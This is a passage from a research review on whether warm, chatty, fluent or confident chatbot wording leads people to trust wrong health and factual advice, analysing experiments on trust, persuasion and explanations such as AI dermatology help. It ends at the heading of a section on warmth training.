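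Participants opened the source pages more often with the friendly chatbot, which is some evidence against the idea that friendliness makes people less careful. It could mean that they felt more need to check the friendly chatbot. However, 38 of the 57 participants clicked no links, while four opened source pages more than 20 times. The variance of these counts was about 16 times their mean. The researchers used a statistical model that assumes the variance and mean are roughly equal after accounting for differences between people, so they probably overstated how certain the result was. They also estimated 18 quantities from 57 people. A few people who clicked often could have produced the finding.

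### The chatbot called Aida

*Chat but Verify*, a preregistered experiment by Liao and Sundar with 477 adults, provides the clearest evidence that a chatty manner raises trust in false health advice. The participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. The assistant's false claims included that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University).

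Some participants used a highly conversational version and others a less conversational one. Users of each version were split into four groups, which either had no way to verify the claims, saw only a cue about verification, had to click a button to check, or could choose whether to check. Each of the eight groups had about 60 people.

People trusted the highly conversational version more, and McVerry reports that they also found its false information more credible. Liao and Sundar explain the higher trust by a weakening of what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The conversational version weakened this assumption, and people who held it less strongly trusted the assistant more. The researchers varied the style but only measured the assumption, so this explanation rests partly on a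 correlation.

The experiment did not isolate warmth. The conversational version of the assistant, called Aida, greeted users and made small talk, but it also recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter, according to a report in the Russian newspaper Век, *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026). Greetings may seem warm, while remembering what someone said may make an assistant seem more capable, and the typing may make it seem more human. None of these features involves acknowledging a patient's fear, and any of them could have produced the effect.

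The size of the effect is also unclear, because neither the abstract nor Penn State's account reports it. With about 240 people for each style, even a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation would usually be statistically significant. The experiment shows that style can matter, but not that many people would give up chemotherapy for ginger. The researchers measured trust and credibility, and no participant had to make a medical decision.

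Checking the claims made them less credible to participants, but seeing the cue alone did not. McVerry describes the cue as a small warning icon, while Век describes it as a button that did not work. Век reports that 61 of the 122 participants who were free to choose checked the claims. People who choose to check may be more sceptical from the start, so the group that had to check is a fairer test of whether checking helps.

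Every participant received false information, which limits both findings. The conversational style might have raised trust in true claims just as much. Checking could only reveal an error, but if the advice had been sound, it might have raised trust. Checking would then have helped people calibrate their trust, not just made them warier. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's department of life sciences communication (LSC, 2026) describes a dissertation experiment by Anqi Shao that also used inaccurate claims, about the MMR vaccine and holistic health. It compared four ways an AI might communicate and asked participants to rate accuracy and trust.

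### What the experiments show about right and wrong advice

Most other recent experiments on empathy or persona also measure only trust or intention. *Health Inquiry with AI* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 48 people in mainland China talked to a chatbot about imaginary health problems. The chatbot expressed empathy through its words, its visual design, both or neither, and participants rated their trust in it and dependency on it. *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design* compared a doctor persona, a breast cancer survivor persona and a control in a cancer-screening chatbot for Black women, and measured trust in the chatbot and intention to use it. *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* measured whether people intended to follow aftercare instructions from a more or less humanlike avatar.

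These designs suit developers who want patients to use a helpful service. They can't show whether the same tone would also make patients more likely to accept wrong advice. The table shows how well the four experiments with the fullest evidence meet the criteria for a decisive one.

| Study | People | Same content in both tones | Advice | Outcome | Effect of the warmer or chattier tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
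| Trzebiński and colleagues | 196 | Mostly | Right only | Ratings and intention | None overall; negative when the chatbot often failed to answer |
| Gomez and colleagues | 49 | No, live chats | Right and wrong | Revised decision | None detected |
| Degachi and colleagues | 57 | Yes | Right and wrong | True-or-false answers | None detected on reliance |
| Liao and Sundar | 477 | Same false claims | Wrong only | Trust and credibility ratings | Higher trust |

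Liao and Sundar's result makes it likely that a conversational manner can raise trust in wrong advice, but none of these experiments has shown that a warm tone leads more people to act on it. The Belgian result is a reason not to assume that kind phrases make correct advice more persuasive. The two experiments that included both correct and wrong advice had 106 participants in total, so they provide evidence against very large effects of mildly friendly wording but little evidence about anything else.

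We therefore still don't know whether warmth makes people worse at telling right advice from wrong. *Medicine or Mirror?* (Shi, 2026) describes a related experiment planned at the University of Amsterdam, which will test whether people trust an AI more when it maintains its position after being challenged, particularly when it also expresses empathy. The live conversations will be more realistic than a script, but the main outcome is again trust. A direct test of how well people tell right advice from wrong would need 2,600 participants. Recruiting that many is possible, since Ruben and colleagues recruited nearly as many for their experiment on wording and labels.

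## Experiments that vary the tone of factual and risk advice

Researchers can more easily test outside medicine whether a warm tone leads people to accept errors, because they can safely tell someone a wrong fact about elephants but not tell a patient that a dangerous mix of drugs is harmless. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this with 199 people, nearly twice the combined total of the two health experiments that gave both right and wrong advice.

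### Right and wrong answers in two tones

Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's suggested answer. Three suggestions were right and three were wrong, and which questions came with wrong suggestions varied at random from person to person. One question asked which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, which passed the test five years later.

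The researchers had the warm version of the chatbot rewrite neutral answers from GPT-4.1, so that the facts would be the same in both tones. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with a cheerful offer to explore the subject further. Each participant saw only one tone. Participants could also message the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or consult any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

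People agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when its tone was warm. The estimated effect was 0.72 in log-odds (p = .030). The odds of accepting an answer are the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of not accepting it, and adding 0.72 to their logarithm multiplies them by

e^0.72 ≈ 2.05

so warmth roughly doubled the odds. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.9 times, which means the true effect could be very small or very large.

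Warmth raised agreement with right answers by almost the same amount as agreement with wrong answers. The increase for right answers was 0.66 in log-odds (p = .057), which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. The two estimates differ by 0.06, far less than the uncertainty in either, so the experiment is not evidence that warmth affects the two kinds of answer differently. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers because only that effect is statistically significant.

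The published estimates can be converted into rough acceptance rates for an otherwise average participant whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong.

| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 35% | 53% |
| Gap between the two | 40 points | 32 points |
| d′ | about 1.1 | about 1.0 |

Warmth most likely made people readier to accept whatever the chatbot suggested, without making them much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers shrank by eight points, mostly because they already accepted most right answers, which left less room for a rise. The measure d′, which corrects for this, hardly changed. The experiment was too small to rule out some decline in people's ability to tell right from wrong answers.

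Accepting more wrong answers did not clearly lead to more mistakes. When the chatbot was wrong, people with the warm version were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .347). This makes sense because three of the four options for each question were wrong, so someone who would have picked a different wrong option would be no less accurate after switching to the chatbot's. Across all six questions, accuracy was slightly higher with the warm chatbot, but not significantly.

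Patients often have only two options, such as going to hospital tonight or waiting until morning. In those cases, accepting a wrong answer always means giving up the right one.

### How strong the evidence is

A p-value of .030 is modest support for an effect that the researchers tested in several ways. When they analysed right and wrong answers together, the effect of warmth on agreement was not significant (p = .077). They also adjusted their estimates for participants' trust in chatbots and for how hard participants thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave both ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers, so the tone could have influenced them. Adjusting for the ratings might have hidden part of the effect or exaggerated it.

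One of the "wrong" answers is also debatable. One question asked what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009, for France, as correct and had the chatbot give 2000 as the wrong answer. They acknowledge that Estonia gave internet access a legal basis in 2000 and that the right answer depends on the wording. Participants got this question wrong most often, but choosing 2000 is weak evidence of gullibility.

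The researchers compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one. Participants rated the neutral version 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm version 5.66. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the answers, only seven people mentioned the tone, and four said it put them off. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". If the effect of tone is real, most people were unaware of it or did not think it worth mentioning.

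The warm tone did not detectably change how often people checked the answers. Checking was mostly habitual, since 82 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth matters later, when a person has found conflicting sources and has to choose between them. That is plausible for wrong answers, which a search would often contradict, but it does not explain why warmth seemed to raise agreement with right answers by nearly as much, since a search would more often have confirmed those.

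### A cheerful assistant against the experts

The same team got a different result in its flood-barrier experiment, in which an assistant argued against a budget that experts had recommended. The researchers varied the assistant's tone and whether it tailored its explanations to the person's job, studies or hobbies. The table shows how far confidence in the experts fell on a 0–100 scale, and how many of the people who had approved the budget then rejected it.

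| Assistant | Fall in confidence | Switched to rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The assistant that used a neutral tone and untailored explanations was the most persuasive. When explanations were untailored, warmth reduced the fall in confidence by 7.7 points, after adjustment for participants' personality and experience with AI (p = .022). When they were tailored, the warm assistant was slightly more persuasive than the neutral one, but not significantly so. Averaged over tailored and untailored explanations, warmth had no detectable effect (p = .431). The experiment therefore does not show that warmth generally makes an assistant less persuasive.

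Decisions hardly differed by tone. Among people who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after talking to a warm assistant (86 of 151), and 57% did after talking to a neutral one (80 of 140). The margin of error on the difference is about ±11 percentage points.

Most of these participants abandoned the experts' recommendation after a short chat with an assistant, which in some cases used no praise, emojis or personal references. Some might have changed their minds anyway when asked again, and the experiment had no group that reconsidered without an assistant. But only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, so people were not just changing their answers at random. The assistant's arguments, or having heard them last, seem to have mattered much more than its tone.

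### Why the two results differ

The two experiments' results on people's final choices conflict less than they appear to. If half of a group accepted a chatbot's wrong answers when its tone was neutral, and the group's members differed from one another as much as participants in the question-answering experiment did, doubling each person's odds of acceptance would raise the share to about 63%. The uncertainty in that experiment allows anything from 51% to 73%. The flood-barrier result allows a rise of up to about 11 points, so both experiments are consistent with warmth increasing acceptance by a few points. In the flood-barrier experiment, though, such an increase would have shown influence rather than overreliance, because there was no correct answer.

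The drop in persuasion is harder to reconcile. Both experiments conveyed warmth in much the same way, through praise and emojis, but this may have suited one setting better than the other. An emoji that is unremarkable next to a fact about dolphins can look frivolous next to an argument about how much a city should set aside for flood risks. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which emoticons in formal settings made people seem less competent without making them seem warmer, and a finding that people who want to be accurate are persuaded more by cold but competent sources than by warm but incompetent ones. Participants rated the plain assistant slightly higher for honesty and lack of bias, at 5.09 out of 7 compared with 4.79 to 4.87 for the others, but these differences were not significant.

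The chatbot's disagreement with the experts may also have mattered. In the question-answering experiment, people saw the chatbot's answer first and judged other sources against it. In the flood-barrier experiment, they had already read the experts' assessment and made a decision. Yazan and colleagues suggest that complimenting people before arguing that they should reconsider may have made the chatbot sound like a salesman, but they did not ask participants whether it did.

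These explanations don't account for why the assistant that was both warm and tailored did about as well as the plain one. The researchers suggest that references to a person's hobbies fit a friendly manner and clash with a neutral one. That is reasonable, but they thought of it after seeing the results. The warm answers were also easier to read than the neutral ones. When the researchers adjusted for readability, the drop in persuasion was no longer significant, so they could not tell whether warmth or readability had caused it.

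In both experiments, the AI also praised questions that the participants had not written. In the question-answering experiment, the chatbot called every question amazing. In the flood-barrier experiment, the warm assistant complimented participants on questions from a list the researchers had given them. Such praise is easy to dismiss, but a person who has struggled to describe an embarrassing symptom might take praise for their question quite differently.

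### Feeling understood without trusting more

Neither tone nor tailoring detectably changed trust in the flood-barrier experiment, even though people noticed the difference in warmth. Several days of friendly conversation may not change trust either. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 52 people from a university in Singapore chat with ChatGPT as a friend for about five minutes on each of five evenings. The same people kept a journal for another five evenings, and the order of the two activities was random.

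Participants rated AI's empathy at 67.8 out of 100 after the week of chatting and 51.6 after the week of journaling, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, which psychologists consider fairly large. Trust was almost the same, at 3.30 out of 5 after chatting and 3.25 after journaling (0.08 standard deviations). Participants rated AI as equally intelligent after both weeks, at 3.70, and did not report feeling more dependent on it.

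This is good evidence that a chatbot can seem much more empathetic without gaining much trust, at least over five days. It is weaker evidence about tone, because Ho and colleagues compared a friendly chatbot with a blank document rather than a neutral chatbot. Participants rated their trust in AI in general, using statements such as "The AI is very reliable", so their ratings might not reflect a change in trust in the chatbot they used. About half the participants journaled after their week of chatting, so any lasting effect of the chats would have made the two weeks look more alike. The experiment also did not require participants to decide whether to follow advice.

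In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) separated warmth from competence more carefully. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each, and had 58 people talk to all nine combinations. Another 57 people talked to versions that varied in cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling). Participants talked about biology, American history, relationships or a healthy lifestyle and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

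Competence had by far the largest effect on trust. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.31 points, compared with 0.60 for warmth. Nearly all of the gain from warmth came between minimal and medium, with no significant gain beyond that. The ratings of the neutral versions in both of Yazan and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary chatbots are already at least moderately warm. If so, adding more warmth should raise trust only slightly, and making a chatbot cold might lower trust more than making it effusive would raise it.

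An earlier claim, based on a survey, was that warmth influences trust in AI more strongly than competence does. Kadambi and colleagues varied both qualities directly and found that competence had the stronger influence. However, their comparison depends on how far apart they set the levels of each quality. A chatbot instructed to seem incompetent can be very bad, and participants perceived the change in competence slightly more strongly than the change in warmth.

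Warmth raised trust by about half a point whether the chatbot seemed competent or incompetent, so it could lead people to overtrust a poor adviser. However, the researchers did not check the accuracy of the answers, so they could not say whether anyone's trust was too high. People would still have trusted a warm chatbot with minimal competence much less than a cold one with maximal competence. That is the right response if they can see the incompetence, but they may not notice it in a wrong medical answer that reads well.

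Medium cognitive empathy raised trust by 0.53 points over minimal cognitive empathy, while affective empathy had no detectable effect on trust. This fits Rubin and colleagues' earlier finding that people accept an AI's understanding more readily than its concern. Cognitive empathy also made the chatbot seem about 0.7 points more competent, but affective empathy did not. People may trust a chatbot that understands their situation because understanding it takes some ability. If so, a patient would be more influenced by "you're worried because your father had the same symptoms" than by "I'm so sad to hear this".

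### The extroverted financial adviser

The evidence that comes closest to showing a harmful gap between trust and quality is from finance. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 64 people in a laboratory played investors with invented preferences, such as steady dividends or fast growth in healthcare. An AI adviser asked about these preferences and then discussed one company at a time, and the participants rated how well each company matched the preferences. A financial expert had already scored the same companies against each investor's preferences.

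Some participants compared two advisers, one instructed to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious and more anxious. They preferred the extroverted adviser and were more satisfied with it, even though its advice was worse. They also reported more emotional trust in it, which is roughly how comfortable they felt relying on it. Takayanagi and colleagues describe users as apparently insensitive to the quality of the advice.

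This result is worrying, but it doesn't show that a warm tone misleads people. The instructions also made the extroverted adviser low in conscientiousness, which may well have made its advice careless. The personality could therefore have changed both the advice and people's feelings about it, without those feelings causing anyone to follow a bad recommendation.

"Worse advice" is also ambiguous, because the researchers judged an adviser by how closely participants' ranking of the companies matched the expert's. A poor match could mean that the adviser gave poor information, or that participants were enjoying the conversation too much to weigh adequate information. Only the latter would be an effect of tone on judgement. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have to give both advisers the same information, as Yazan and colleagues did with their rewritten answers.

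Even so, the experiment resembles real products in one important way, because a company that gives its chatbot a livelier personality does not hold the content of its advice fixed. If customers prefer the version with worse advice, satisfaction ratings would lead the company to choose it.

### How far this applies to a frightened patient

Participants in these experiments had little reason to be afraid, because they could lose at most a ten-pence bonus for a wrong answer about dolphins and faced no penalty for a bad decision about an invented city's flood defences. Fear could strengthen or weaken the effect of warmth. A woman who has just found a lump might rely on the first warm, reassuring answer she gets, or she might check every source she can find because the stakes are so high.

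*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University (Oleksa, 2026), offers a hint about uncertainty, which frightened patients usually also feel. In the study, 108 people judged four moral dilemmas on a scale from 0 to 100, including which of two patients should get the last intensive-care bed. They then received a chatbot's advice and could change their answers. One version of the chatbot used caring phrases such as "That sounds like a really difficult position to be in", which is closer to what a patient might read than a row of emojis.

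The average weight of advice was 0.26 with the caring chatbot and 0.19 with the neutral one, and the differences between conditions were not significant. Among the half of participants who were less confident in their first answers, the weight was 0.28 with the caring chatbot and 0.11 with the neutral one. The caring tone made no difference among the more confident half. In Gomez and colleagues' health experiment, less confident people moved further towards the advice, whatever its tone.

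This result may well not hold up. Oleksa made about sixteen such comparisons, and this one is not statistically significant after correcting for that number. Participants also did not rate the caring chatbot as warmer than the neutral one, so it is unclear what would have influenced them. The result would be important if it did hold up, because the people most influenced by kindness would be those least able to judge the advice. However, the dilemmas had no right answers, so moving towards the advice was not a mistake.

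The small rise in general readiness to agree is the finding most likely to carry over to patients. It appeared with answers on several subjects, and it does not require people to notice the warmth. Kadambi and colleagues also found that trust did not differ between personal topics, including healthy living, and impersonal ones, although their participants were mostly students asking about everyday habits. The loss of persuasion in the flood-barrier experiment is less likely to carry over, since it appeared only without tailoring and may have depended on emojis in a formal argument. None of the experiments with known wrong answers used a sentence that recognises a patient's fear, which is different from praise or decoration.

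The flood-barrier experiment may be most relevant to patients whose chatbot disagrees with their doctor. Its experts were strangers to the participants, and people will often trust a doctor who has examined them more than an anonymous panel. But patients at the Chinese hospital who had access to a chatbot were less inclined to follow their doctors' advice. If these patients respond to arguments as the flood-barrier participants did, making the chatbot less friendly would do little to stop them from following the chatbot when the doctor is right.

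## Fluency, confident wording and persuasive explanations

Warm chatbot answers are often easier to read than neutral ones, so they may persuade people because they are readable rather than because they are warm. In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues could not separate the effect of warmth from that of readability. Confident wording, extra length and a list of reasons can also make an answer more convincing, and a chatbot can provide all three without sounding warm.

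### Why easy text can seem true

Psychologists call the ease or difficulty of taking in information "processing fluency" (Schwarz, 2018). People seem to treat this ease as a clue that a statement is true. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), 229 students judged 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some appeared on a white screen in easily visible blue or red, and others in fainter colours such as yellow. Students more often judged a statement true when its colour was easy to see.

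The effect was tiny, about 0.13 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen easy statement would seem truer than a randomly chosen hard one about 54% of the time. The true effect may be even smaller. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not rate them as truer. When they pooled their results with earlier studies, the effect of colour contrast looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

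Chatbot answers are all about equally legible, so text colour hardly matters for them. How easily a reader can grasp the meaning matters more. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) compared how legibility and ease of understanding affect truth ratings. Participants read trivia statements, then rated a second set for truth on a six-point scale. Half of the second set were paraphrases of statements from the first, which made their meaning familiar. In the first experiment, high contrast raised truth ratings from 4.26 to 4.36, while familiar meaning raised them from 4.09 to 4.52. In the second, high contrast raised ratings by 0.24 points and familiar meaning by 0.82.

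Many other experiments have found that repetition makes claims seem truer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects.

None of this shows that plain words make health advice more believable. Vogel and colleagues made the meaning easier to process by repeating it, not by simplifying the language. In two experiments for a thesis, Henderson tried to replicate a finding that concrete wording seems truer than abstract wording, but found no effect large enough to matter. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* reviewed 40 articles, but only five of the studies concerned health care. One experiment in the review came close to measuring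 action. People who read exercise instructions in an unclear font expected the exercise to take more time and skill, and were less willing to do it.

### One answer rewritten four ways

Suppose someone who takes simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, asks whether they can drink grapefruit juice. They should avoid it. The table gives a plain answer and four versions that each change one quality but keep the same advice.

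| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | Avoid grapefruit juice while taking simvastatin. It can raise the level of the drug in your blood, which can damage your muscles. |
| Less fluent | Concomitant ingestion of grapefruit juice and simvastatin is inadvisable, owing to the potential elevation of plasma drug concentration and consequent myotoxicity. |
| More confident | I am certain that you should avoid grapefruit juice while taking simvastatin. It can raise the level of the drug in your blood, which can damage your muscles. |
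| Longer | Avoid grapefruit juice while taking simvastatin. In other words, grapefruit juice is a drink to stay away from for as long as you take this drug. It can raise the level of the drug in your blood, which can damage your muscles. |
| Warmer | I can see why you'd worry about this. Avoid grapefruit juice while taking simvastatin. It can raise the level of the drug in your blood, which can damage your muscles. |

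Even these versions do not separate the features perfectly. The technical version is harder to read, but it may also sound more expert. The longer one adds no new reason, but it repeats the advice, and repetition can make a claim seem truer. The warm sentence adds eight words, so a careful researcher would add a neutral sentence of the same length to the plain answer, such as "You asked about a drink and a medicine." To measure overreliance, the researcher would also need to pair each version with one stating that the juice is safe.

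Several earlier studies changed more than one thing at once. In Ayers and colleagues' comparison, ChatGPT's answers were both longer and kinder than the doctors'. Liao and Sundar's chattier assistant also recalled earlier messages. Denecke and Gabarron's confident and tentative answers also gave different medical advice.

### Longer explanations and surer wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied confidence and length separately. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions covered school and professional subjects and trivia.

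In the main experiment, 179 people read nine kinds of response, which combined three levels of confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. More confident wording strongly raised people's estimates for all three models. Longer explanations also raised them, even though the answer was the same.

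Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a person gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured no real difference by about four to one.

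People did slightly better in a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, scoring about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out some of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

A long explanation usually contains more reasons than a short one, so readers may have responded to the reasons rather than the length. Changing how confident an explanation sounded could also change its argument. For example, one question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The right answer is their velocity, but the long "not sure" version suggested that they might move in different directions, which is impossible for carts stuck together. A reader could doubt that answer because of the bad physics as much as the hesitant opening.

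The researchers also chose many questions that were hard for the models, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People who expected a typical chatbot to do better were overconfident about these answers, but might not be overconfident about answers to everyday questions. Their trouble telling right answers from wrong ones is more worrying, because it left them little basis for deciding when to disagree with the model. On multiple-choice questions, they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

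### Explanations of a skin diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations have a similar effect on medical decisions. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. After a short lesson on the warning signs, each person judged 12 photographs, once with AI help and once without. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI classified ten correctly and two incorrectly.

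An image-recognition model, not a chatbot, classified the photographs. One group saw only its prediction and confidence level. The other groups got a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction, photographs of similar cases, or a written explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4V. The researchers told GPT-4V the diagnosis and asked it to explain the reasons for it to a layperson, even when the diagnosis was wrong. The table shows how each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

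| Help from the AI | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The paper and the press coverage write these changes with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. Across all groups, for example, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, and the paper calls this a gain of 6.1%. The relative gain would be 8.8%. The figures for the written explanation also fit together as points:

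(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7

The gain of about 13 points and the loss of about 21 measure the combined effect of the prediction and the explanation, although Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, attributes them to the explanations. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. After adjusting for differences between participants, the extra loss was 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. The explanation probably did some harm of its own, but that harm may have been slight.

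Because there were only two possible diagnoses, lower accuracy on photographs that the AI got wrong means that more people agreed with the AI. The explanation raised agreement with right and wrong predictions by similar amounts, so its main effect seems to have been to make people more willing to follow the AI. If those amounts stayed the same, people would make fewer mistakes with the explanation than with the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation treats all mistakes as equal, although missing a melanoma is far worse than having a harmless mole checked.

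According to Columbia DBMI, lead author Orson Xu attributes the effect partly to fluency. The experiment cannot confirm this, because no group read the same reasons in clumsy prose. The researchers told GPT-4V to write short bullet points and to list only signs it was certain of, so the written explanation differed from the prediction alone in content, length, plain wording and confidence, all at once. The explanation contained no sympathy or praise, so an explanation can make people more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis even without warmth.

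The reasons alone could explain much of the effect. In one case the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. A participant who had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign could look at the photograph and agree. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but often cited ones that were unclear or only partly present. People who accepted such an explanation were weighing evidence, not just responding to smooth prose, but they lacked the experience to judge how strong the evidence was.

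Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The preprint supports the narrower claim that, when the AI was right, poor written explanations helped people more than poor heat maps or poorly matched cases did. That may be because readers can still find the conclusion in a poor written explanation but not in a poor heat map.

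### Whether medical training protects against a wrong explanation

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points, whichever kind of help they received. This is weaker evidence that they resisted the AI's errors than it seems, because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would also have shown no loss of accuracy.

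A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives some further support. The researchers called people deferential if they were right only on photographs that the AI also got right, and more students than physicians met this definition. But someone who ignored the AI and could not diagnose the hardest cases would meet it too, so the difference may partly reflect skill. Physicians were 19 percentage points more likely to meet it when they saw the AI's answer and written explanation before making their own diagnosis.

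Other research on doctors is mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with AI without explanations. Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023), in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, found that explanations made three experienced doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were given, although between 5% and 30% of the model's outputs contained possible errors. A newer study tested physicians with and without a language model and reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Training probably helps doctors check explanations, but bad explanations can still mislead them.

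### Plausibility and what readers already believe

A competing explanation is that style matters little, and that people mainly accept advice that sounds plausible and agrees with what they already believe. Participants in Landrum and colleagues' study preferred the advice they expected, whoever gave it. Most people in Denecke and Gabarron's survey rejected the claim that heartburn is never dangerous, even though it was worded simply and confidently.

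An experiment by Unkelbach and Rom, which Vogel and colleagues describe, set fluency against prior information. After people had read that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera, they responded faster to the statement that *Falstaff* was his last opera, but believed it less. The second statement, which is true, was easier to process because so much of it was familiar, but it contradicted what they had just read. Similarly, a patient who reads a chatbot's wrong explanation could then find a doctor's correct one less believable.

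Vogel and colleagues reply that response times reflect both how easily people see a sentence and how easily they fit it into what they know, and that only the second should affect belief. This preserves the fluency account, but if fluency includes how well a claim fits with memory, it becomes hard to distinguish from plausibility.

The rival account has more difficulty explaining the effects of repetition. *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (Fazio, Rand and Pennycook, 2019) found that repetition raised belief even in claims that most people could easily recognise as true or false. *The illusory truth effect* (Udry and Barber, 2024), a review, concludes that repetition also raises belief in claims that contradict what people know. *Repetition boosts belief in false climate claims even for climate science advocates* (PsyPost) describes a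 study in which repetition influenced strong and weak supporters of climate science equally.

Both accounts can be right, because a small influence has the most effect when people are undecided. If something about an answer shifted everyone's judgement by 0.37 standard deviations, the size of the repetition effect, agreement with Denecke and Gabarron's wrong answers would rise from 11% to about 20% for heartburn and from 36% to about 50% for the headache. Plausibility would still account for most of the difference between the two answers, but the shift would persuade more people of the headache answer, which was already more believable. Fazio and colleagues also found that repetition had the largest effect on ambiguous statements.

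Explanations can make an error seem plausible. People without medical training seldom have a firm belief about whether a mole's border is too uneven, so a chatbot's reasons may become their main evidence. Prior beliefs protect people better when the advice contradicts something nearly everyone knows, such as that chest pain can be serious.

Relying on fluency can be reasonable. Unkelbach's *Reversing the Truth Effect* suggests that people learn from experience that easily processed statements tend to be true. When he trained participants on material in which easily processed statements tended to be false, they began to trust such statements less. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a mathematical model to argue that giving repeated claims more credence improves accuracy when a source is usually truthful but sometimes makes mistakes. A chatbot that is usually right may meet that condition.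 But it can explain a wrong diagnosis as smoothly as a right one, so the ease of reading a particular answer does little to help a patient decide whether to believe it.

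## Whether training a model to be warm makes it less accurate

Training a model to be warm may change its advice as well as its tone. Two papers from 2026 differ on whether this training makes the advice less accurate.

### Five models trained to sound warmer

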